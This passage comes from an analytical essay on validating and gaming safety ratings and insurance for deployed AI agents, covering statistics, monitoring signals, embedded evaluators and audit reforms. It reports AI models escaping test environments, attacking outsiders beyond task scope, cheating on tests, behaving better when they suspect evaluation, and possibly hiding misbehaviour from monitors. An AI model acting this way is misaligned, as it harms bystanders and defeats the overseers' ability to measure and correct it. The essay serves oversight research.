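Differences between developers are a bigger obstacle. Two developers with the same score won't have exactly the same incident rate, because their products and customers differ. Let *k* be the standard deviation of the true rates among equally rated developers, divided by the average of those rates. If *N* incidents are needed when all are independent, then roughly *N*/(1 − *Nk*²/9) are needed with nine developers split about evenly between the groups.

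| Increase in rate | Independent incidents | *k* = 0.10 | *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 456 | 923 | No number is enough |
| 50% | 191 | 242 | No number is enough |
| 100% | 65 | 70 | 120 |
| 200% | 26 | 27 | 32 |

More incidents give a better estimate of each developer's rate, but there are still only nine developers. If *k* is above about 0.37, even a doubled rate can't be detected with 80% power, and *k* may well be higher than that among real developers.

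Comparing ranks doesn't avoid the problem, because with nine developers the correlation must be about 0.7 to be statistically significant. If a rating put eight of the nine in the right order, but the developer it ranked second safest had the highest incident rate, the correlation would be only 0.53. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true correlation would have to be about 0.8, which would be hard for any rating to achieve.

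Rating deployers would provide a much larger sample, since thousands of companies use AI agents. But many of them depend on the same few models, so a single fault could harm them all at once. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared fault occurs with probability *q*, the variance of an insurer's average loss per customer never falls below *q*(1 − *q*) times the squared difference between the average loss with and without the fault, however many customers the insurer has. For example, if customers lose an average of $10 in a normal year and $1,000 in a year with a shared fault, and there is a 5% chance of a shared fault each year, the standard deviation stays above $215. A researcher who treated every deployer as independent when testing a rating would likewise be far too confident in the result.

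### Catastrophes that have never happened

Some ratings are meant partly to warn of unprecedented disasters, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system. The kind of test described above cannot validate these warnings, because there are no events to count.

A few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about how likely one is. Suppose one rater thinks that each of the nine developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and another puts the chance at 0.1%. The probability of no catastrophe in five years is 64% if the first is right (0.99⁴⁵) and 96% if the second is right (0.999⁴⁵), so that record would favour the second rater by only 1.5 to 1. It would provide no evidence about which developers are the most dangerous, since every ranking of the nine fits it equally well. By then, the developers would also be running very different systems.

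Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Leung and colleagues list conditions that make a risk insurable, including a probability that insurers can assess, largely independent losses and a limit on the largest loss. An AI catastrophe might meet none of these three conditions.

That leaves proxies, which are more common events that might lead to a catastrophe. An agent escaping a test environment is a reasonable proxy, because many scenarios for losing control of AI include a step like that. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". If a rating is meant to measure the risk of losing control but can't predict which developers' agents escape, there is good reason to distrust it.

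Passing such a test is less informative, because a proxy measures only the rate of escapes. The risk of a catastrophe that begins with an escape is that rate multiplied by the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. If a developer has half as many escapes as its competitors, but its more capable agents make each one ten times as likely to end in disaster, its overall risk is five times as high. Proxies and harm also diverged under the American law on truckers' hours, where violations fell but crashes didn't. A capable model might also hide its misbehaviour, and its developer would then record fewer near misses as the danger grew.

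Aviation investigators can check which near misses matter because planes sometimes crash. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an industry count of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, although only 57% had a published final report. Nobody can make the same check for an AI catastrophe. A rater could show that its score predicts escapes from test environments, but it would still have to judge what happens after an escape to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

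## Choosing what to measure about a deployed AI system from outside

Once a rater has chosen which harm to predict, it needs signals that appear before the harm. The signals it can get depend on who cooperates. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the deployer has full records of what its agents did, and only the developer knows how it uses a model before release. No one appears to have tested whether any of these signals predicts later harm from AI. The case for each rests on plausibility and, for some, on similar signals in cybersecurity and car insurance.

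### What a rater can measure without permission

| Signal | Harm it might predict | Updates | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests through the public interface | Bad advice, leaked data, help with crimes | Daily | Low for each system | Rare failures; behaviour with a customer's own tools and data |
| Changes between versions | New faults after an update | At each update | Low once the tests exist | Changes that the tests don't cover |
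| Time taken to fix reported flaws | Repeated misuse of a known flaw | Monthly | Moderate, because the rater has to find flaws | Flaws that nobody reports |
| Published documentation | Failures due to missing safeguards | When documents change | Low | Whether the company does what it has written |
| Known incidents | Similar incidents | As reports appear | Low | Unreported incidents |

In repeated testing, the rater gives the AI system a fixed set of tasks through the interface that customers use and counts the failures. This is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system passes all *n* tests, the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably possible satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes *p* roughly 3/*n*. A system that passes 1,000 tests could still fail about once in every 333 tasks. If customers gave it a million tasks a week, it would fail about 3,000 of them.

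Comparing versions also takes many tests. A rater needs about 1,140 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%. At an assumed $2 a task, each version costs about $2,300 to test. A rater could easily afford this for nine developers' main models, but testing 3,000 deployers' systems once would cost nearly $7 million.

The time a developer takes to fix flaws is worth measuring because patching cadence was the best predictor in Marsh McLennan's study of security scores. A rater could report a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, then retry it and reworded versions of it every day until none of them work. The share of flaws fixed within 30 days is a better measure than the average repair time, which leaves out flaws that never get fixed. A developer that fixes three flaws in five days each and ignores seven others has an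 average repair time of five days, even though it has fixed only 30% of the flaws. A slow repair may also mean that the flaw is hard to fix, not that the developer is careless.

Documentation is easy to read but can hide large gaps. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document in which the company disclosed the gap, says Anthropic hadn't noticed. An outsider could have known that the filters existed, but not that they were off for contractors.

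### Why a score needs a version and a configuration

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how well an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 could hack by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent).

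But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. The 21% applies only to that configuration, so it doesn't show how often a released model with safeguards would do the same. Likewise, a good result with the safeguards on would have revealed little about the risk with them off.

A rating should name the model version and the configuration (everything around the model in the deployed system) it covers, because either can change without notice. A developer may replace the model but keep the product name, or a deployer may let an agent issue refunds that a person used to approve. The published score then describes a system that customers no longer use. Telematics has less of this problem, since drivers change little from month to month.

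Suppose a developer updates a model every 60 days without announcing it, and a rater retests the model every 30 days. If the two schedules are unrelated, the score will be out of date for an average of 15 days after each update, or a quarter of the time. A short daily test could narrow the gap. The rater would look for a change in how often the model gives each kind of answer, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days even if it hasn't been updated. If the rater found a change, it would mark the score as provisional until it had repeated the full set of tests.

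To signal its own changes, the deployer could publish a hash of its configuration file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. The rater would then know when to retest without seeing the deployer's confidential instructions.

### What deployers' records add

| Signal | Harm it might predict | Updates | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of what agents did | Deleted data, wrong payments, leaks | Daily | High, for storage, privacy protection and review | Actions outside the logged tools; bad advice that people act on later |
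| Permissions granted | How bad a failure could be | At each change | Low | How often the agent fails |
| Human overrides | Errors that get past reviewers | Weekly | Low if software records approvals | Errors that reviewers don't notice |
| Near misses | Worse versions of the same failure | Weekly | Moderate, because someone has to grade them | Events that nobody recognises as near misses |

These records are the closest match to telematics because they cover real use, not a sample of tests. They also show how many tasks the agent did, which is its exposure. An attempt to delete a file without permission is a bit like hard braking. Such attempts usually do no damage, but they are probably more common among agents that will eventually cause a loss.

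People can't read every log. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines machine-made labels for many records with correct labels for a few. The method can detect a harmful change while limiting the rate of false alarms.

Override counts are easy to misread because they depend on how many errors reviewers catch as well as how many the agent makes. Suppose one company's agent makes 10 errors per 1,000 tasks and its staff catch 9 of them, while another's makes 5 and its staff catch 2. The second company has fewer overrides, but three times as many errors get through. To find out how attentive reviewers are, a rater could have the deployer plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

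Near misses also need grading by severity, since an agent that opens the wrong folder is less serious than one that breaks out of a restricted environment and lies about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a useful way to do this. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits and by how deceptive it was.

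Many deployers may refuse to share any of this. Only about 15% of eligible drivers completed monitoring in Jin and Vasserman's study, and a company has more to lose, because its logs contain customers' data and could become evidence in a lawsuit. The company could send only totals, but the rater would then need to check them against samples of the logs.

### Three proposals for continual scores

Three proposals from 2026 would turn records like these into a running estimate of risk. None includes a test on real losses from AI agents.

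The July blueprint by Trout and colleagues most resembles telematics. An insurer would start with frequent audits, then form partnerships with cloud companies and model providers to track how much a customer uses AI and whether its safeguards are on. It would base its price partly on these records and the system's specifications. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a few agreements could cover most customers. But usage data is more like mileage than braking, because a provider can count the requests that reach its model but may not know what the agent then did inside the customer's own systems. The provider would also be supplying evidence about its own product.

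In June, Xu and colleagues proposed pricing insurance from an agent's trace, the record of each tool it used and each message it sent. Their method gives every action a score

*r* = α(*w*₁σ(β) + *w*₂γ + *w*₃δ + *w*₄ε)

where α is how irreversible the action is, β is how much it could affect, γ is how uncertain its effects are, δ is how late in the task it comes, and ε is how clearly the agent caused the result. The *w*s are weights, and σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an agent that only reads files scores zero however sensitive the files are. That makes sense for deletions but not for leaks.

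The method then combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions to estimate *p*, the probability of a claim. The expected claim is

*L* = *pv*(1 − ρ) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

where *v* is the average of ε over the trace, ρ is the share of the loss that the customer bears, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose *p* is 1%, *v* is 0.8 and ρ is 10%. If a failure would cost $60,000, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $40,000, the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $288.

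On simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 when everyone using a product paid the same price. But Xu and colleagues also used their own rules to calculate the "true" losses, so the small error mostly shows that the method can reproduce its own assumptions. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but doesn't show that they predict claims.

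The tests on real traces are more informative. On 5,000 coding runs, the action scores had an AUC of 63.7% (guessing would get 50%), and a neural network given the raw sequence of tools got 67.6%. The outcome being predicted seems to have been task failure, not a loss to anybody. On another 1,000 traces, using the scores to decide when a person should intervene reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, but the losses and the effectiveness of intervening were both assumed.

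CENTRY, which Banerjee and Raju published in November, is a statistical model for estimating risk while an AI system runs. It defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. CENTRY can't observe this directly, so it predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the real interaction differs, and updates its estimates of the risk from the data, the hardware and the model. It tracks short-term behaviour separately from these slower-moving risks, so one odd conversation shouldn't change the long-term rating much. If the combined risk exceeds a set limit, CENTRY adjusts how the system uses its data, hardware or model.

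However, surprise alone doesn't measure harm, since a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice every day is perfectly predictable. Banerjee and Raju accept that someone must first define harm and an acceptable level of it for each use. Their basic version of CENTRY leaves out human oversight, outside tools and the setting in which a company uses the system, though they say a user could add these. For now, they support CENTRY with an illustrative example and mathematical proofs that hold under stated assumptions.

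### What only a developer can show

| Signal | Harm it might predict | Updates | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal incidents | Escapes and break-ins by agents | Monthly or quarterly | High, because someone must search huge numbers of records | Incidents that the search doesn't find |
| Monitoring records | Misbehaviour that continues unnoticed | Quarterly | High, because evaluators need inside access | Kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors weren't built for |
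| Tests of unreleased models | Harm during internal use; faults in the next release | At each major internal model | High | Changes made after the test |

A rater that tests only released models starts too late for some harms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, including whether its monitors cover every use. (Apollo also sells a monitoring tool and works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument.)

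Even developers can struggle to count their own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have had internet access. The search found three cases of a model breaking into real computer systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August after noticing overlooked records while preparing data for METR. Anthropic then used software to search about 481 million records for signs of internet access. An AI model reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records and found no other case as serious.

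The outside request seems to have improved the count, so access may be useful even before the evaluator publishes anything. But the totals still depend on how hard each developer searches. An evaluator can get comparable evidence by examining several developers at once, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that the four companies used internally, over a one-month window.

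### How much the public version left out

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of its safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

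A rater with only the public version would probably have scored the monitoring too highly, however carefully they read it, because the examples were missing. Companies have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing a weakness in a monitor could help someone exploit it, but public evidence will then tend to make their monitoring look better than it is. One review of one company can't show how large this error usually is. The review was also fairly light, based on a single document and not on the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

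The review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to, which is a long delay for a continuous rating.

METR had much more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

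Readers couldn't check much of the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, so a rater can at least tell which conclusions it has to take on trust.

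### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

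OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations taking part: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task).

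OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even Anthropic's arrangement can't work as a check. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Such ties might disqualify an accountant from an audit. In its October review, METR criticised Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" even though Anthropic could have blocked publication, which is some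 evidence against Gyges's argument. But a developer's power to withdraw access is a serious problem for a rating, because the developers that expect the worst scores have the most reason to use it.

Embedded evaluators don't yet produce anything like a score. They can investigate whatever looks worrying, but if teams at two companies ask different questions, it's hard to rank the companies from their findings. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants repeatable tests as well as access. A rating would need the same few measurements at every developer, with room for evaluators to investigate further.

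### A sample scorecard

A scorecard for a deployed agent could take signals from all three levels of access. It would state the model version, the configuration hash and the date of the last full test. It would leave out past incidents so that researchers could test whether it predicts later harm better than a simple count of those incidents does.

| Signal | Unit | Update interval | Whose consent |
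|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in repeated tests | Failures per 1,000 test tasks | Weekly, and after any detected update | Nobody's |
| Repair of reported flaws | Percentage fixed within 30 days | Monthly | Nobody's |
| Unauthorised actions attempted | Attempts per 10,000 tasks | Daily | Deployer's |
| Freedom to act alone | Percentage of tasks in which the agent could take an irreversible step without approval | At each configuration change | Deployer's |
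| Quality of human review | Percentage of planted errors caught | Monthly | Deployer's |
| Quality of internal monitoring | Percentage of planted misbehaviour caught | Quarterly | Developer's |
| Speed of discovery | Median days from an internal incident to its discovery | Quarterly | Developer's |

The last two figures should be considered together, because a developer that never finds its incidents has no delay to report. If a company refuses access, the rater should leave the entry blank instead of giving it the worst mark, since companies may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The rater should also publish the seven figures separately until there is enough data on later harm to justify weights for combining them.

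## How a rating of AI systems could be gamed, and how to make gaming harder

Once contracts or insurance premiums depend on a scorecard, a company can improve its score by making its AI system safer or by gaming the scorecard. Most companies will probably do some of both, and more of whichever is cheaper.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. This helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and staff would respond to a bonus. Similarly, if a rating rewards AI developers for fixing reported flaws quickly, their engineers may spend less time looking for unreported ones.

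### Higher scores and worse predictions

Suppose an insurer starts basing five developers' premiums on their safety scores. None becomes safer, but some find easy ways to raise their scores.

| Developer | Incidents per million tasks, both years | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 80 | 82 |
| B | 4 | 70 | 74 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 64 |
| D | 8 | 50 | 85 |
| E | 10 | 40 | 75 |

The average score rises from 60 to 76, while the average incident rate stays at 6. The scores at first ranked the developers correctly by safety, but afterwards the rank correlation between score and safety is −0.1, so the ranking is useless. An insurer that covered only developers scoring 75 or more would at first have accepted just A. Now it would accept A, D and E, which average 6.7 incidents, more than the average of 6 for all five.

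Prediction can also get worse while developers really do become safer. Suppose a developer starts at safety level *n*, and each point of score is worth *w* to it. If the cost of the next point rises in proportion to the points already gained, the developer will gain *aw* points through real safety work and *bw* through gaming, where *a* and *b* are higher when that kind of effort is cheaper. Its true safety is then *n* + *aw*, but its score is *n* + *aw* + *bw*. If *a* is the same for every developer and *b* is unrelated to *n*, the correlation between score and true safety is

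σₙ / √(σₙ² + *w*²σ_b²)

where σₙ and σ_b are the standard deviations of *n* and *b*. With σₙ = 10 and σ_b = 5, the correlation is 0.89 when *w* is 1 and only 0.45 when *w* is 4. Yet the higher stakes also quadruple the real improvement, from *a* to 4*a*. A government that only wants safer developers might accept this trade, but an insurer that needs to tell them apart would not.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, reach a similar conclusion from a fuller model. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about how good people are at gaming and less about how they would otherwise behave. Showing the same information to more observers raises the stakes, so it can become less useful to those who already had it. For example, a security score might predict insurance claims well while only insurers use it, but less well once banks start using it to choose suppliers.

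### Improving only what the rater tests

Crash tests show how closely manufacturers' improvements can follow what is tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier that hit only the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a top rating for the passenger's side too.

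The manufacturers had made drivers safer, so this was only partly gaming. Still, a buyer who took the rating to cover the whole car would have overestimated how well it protected the passenger. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well. But adding a test often moves the problem elsewhere, as when truckers obeyed the monitored limit on hours and drove less safely.

AI developers can prepare a model for a test by training it on similar questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which may differ from those a hospital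 or bank needs answered.

A model can also pick up test answers without its developer intending it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to public tests leak onto the web through academic papers and blog posts, where a model may find them while searching. In some cases the model also recognised the test and obtained its answers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported finding cheating in all its tests of models' hacking abilities.

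The usual way to make gaming harder is to keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. A rater could write 1,000 tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. Because the split was random, a developer that later did much better on the public tasks than on the secret ones had probably prepared for them. With pass rates of around 90%, the rater would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 percentage points. Secret tasks don't help with a harm that none of the 1,000 tasks covers.

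### Behaving differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the excess by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and European regulators later added road tests.

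Gaming can be unintentional. Volkswagen's engineers had to design software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model may behave better under test without anyone having planned it, and its developer may not know.

Some results are already hard to interpret because models may behave better when they suspect a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the task. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer. But Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, while the newer models suggested this much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's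 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains it.

A more direct way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the instructions mentioned a test of behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but raters could easily repeat it.

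If a model did behave this way in general, its score would depend heavily on how many tests it recognised. If it recognised half of them, the rater would measure a cheating rate of 20.5% (the average of 34% and 7%). If a later version recognised 90%, the measured rate would fall to 9.7%, even if it treated customers the same way as before.

Developers publish some figures on how often models treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which a rater would need to know to correct a score.

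More realistic tests would make gaming harder. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably distinguish from real use. Newer models may be better at this, so a rater would have to recheck for each version. Raters could also use records of real tasks, if deployers agree to share them. This is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road.

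Until such evidence is available, raters should treat good and bad test results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

### Choosing which version gets the score

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

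Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each result includes some luck. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three equally good versions will score about 8 points above their true level on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above it. A company should release its best model, so picking the best version isn't dishonest in itself, but the published score includes the luck that made that version look best. A fresh test of the chosen version would remove this upward bias.

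Private testing also gave companies more data for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed users one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

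"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Arena publish every result permanently and limit how many versions a company can test privately at once, perhaps to three. It also notes that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. The simplest way for a safety rater to guard against this is to buy access as an ordinary customer and test the version it receives.

### Turning away risky cases

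New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon could lower these rates by operating better or by avoiding patients who were sicker than the adjustment allowed for. When Schneider and Epstein surveyed Pennsylvania's heart surgeons in 1996, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

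In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the reports began. Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs. At least at first, the reports seem to have done more harm than good.

AI deployers could do the same by not giving their agents difficult work. Suppose an agent handles 900 easy tasks with a 1% failure rate and 100 hard ones with a 10% failure rate, for 19 failures in all. If the company stops giving it the hard tasks, the agent's failure rate falls from 1.9% to 1%. But if tired staff then do the hard tasks and fail at 15% of them, total failures rise to 24. To catch this, a rater would have to record which tasks the agent no longer does and what happens to them. Refusing a task is sometimes the safe choice,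 so the rater shouldn't automatically penalise refusals.

### Disputing assets and hiding incidents

Companies can raise a security score based on outside observation by persuading the rater that a faulty computer isn't theirs. They are often right, because it is hard to tell who uses an internet address. SecurityScorecard accepts that users must be able to verify which addresses it has assigned to a company.

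Even honest corrections can bias a score if companies report only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a rater attributes 50 faults to a company, but 5 are on addresses that belong to someone else, and the rater has missed 5 on the company's own machines, so the total is still right. If the company disputes only the faults that aren't its own, its count falls to 45 although it has repaired nothing. The rater could avoid this by checking the company's whole list of addresses after a successful dispute, instead of only deleting the disputed ones.

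A company could also move its worst systems to a subsidiary or supplier. No one appears to have measured how common this is. Keeping transferred systems on the original owner's record for a year would reduce the incentive, though it would be unfair to a company that sold part of its business for other reasons. An AI developer could also blame an incident on the company that deployed the system.

Hiding incidents is a more serious form of gaming because the people affected don't know to protect themselves. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for a year, while a US regulator was investigating an earlier breach. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction.

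Whether hiding pays depends on the penalty and the chance of discovery. Let *L* be what a company loses by disclosing an incident, *p* the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and *F* the extra penalty for having hidden it. Hiding has an expected cost of *p*(*L* + *F*), so a company that cares only about money will disclose if

*F* > *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*

To deter a company from hiding incidents, the penalty must be more than nine times the cost of disclosure if 10% of hidden incidents come out, but only more than that cost if half do. Random checks of incident records can therefore replace very large fines. An auditor could search a random sample of an agent's logs and check how many of the incidents it found the company had already reported. If the company had reported 6 out of 10, its published total would probably need to rise by about two-thirds.

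Penalties for concealing incidents may lead a company to search for them less, because it can't conceal an incident it never found. To counter this, the rater can also test the company's monitoring with planted misbehaviour.

### When the rated company pays

The rater may also have reasons to distort a score. If a company can choose and pay its own rater, a strict rater may lose business. Credit ratings tend to be higher when the borrower pays for them than when investors do, according to research by Jiang and colleagues cited by Knapp and Stelzeneder. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which the gap was wider when the agency paid by the borrower had more business at stake.

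Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The 473 plants in the study, mostly textile factories, paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for a year's audit. Taking the measurements would have cost much more than that, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system that lasted two years. It assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

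The engineers also rechecked some plants still using the old system, to see how honestly its auditors reported. The auditors had reported 93% of readings for particles in chimney smoke as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because the auditors thought a narrow pass would attract less attention than a very clean result.

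Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, which is only just statistically significant, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

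Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Honest reports might not have reduced pollution if nobody had been willing to act on them.

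Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses had a separate effect. But paying auditors from a central fund might achieve little if plants could still choose lenient ones, as might random assignment if nobody checked the readings.

An insurer or regulator could copy most of Gujarat's audit reform for AI by paying raters from a common fund, assigning them at random and having someone else repeat a fifth of their tests. Finding enough raters would be difficult, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models in depth, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Ratings would also cost more, as Gujarat's audits cost nearly twice as much after the reform.

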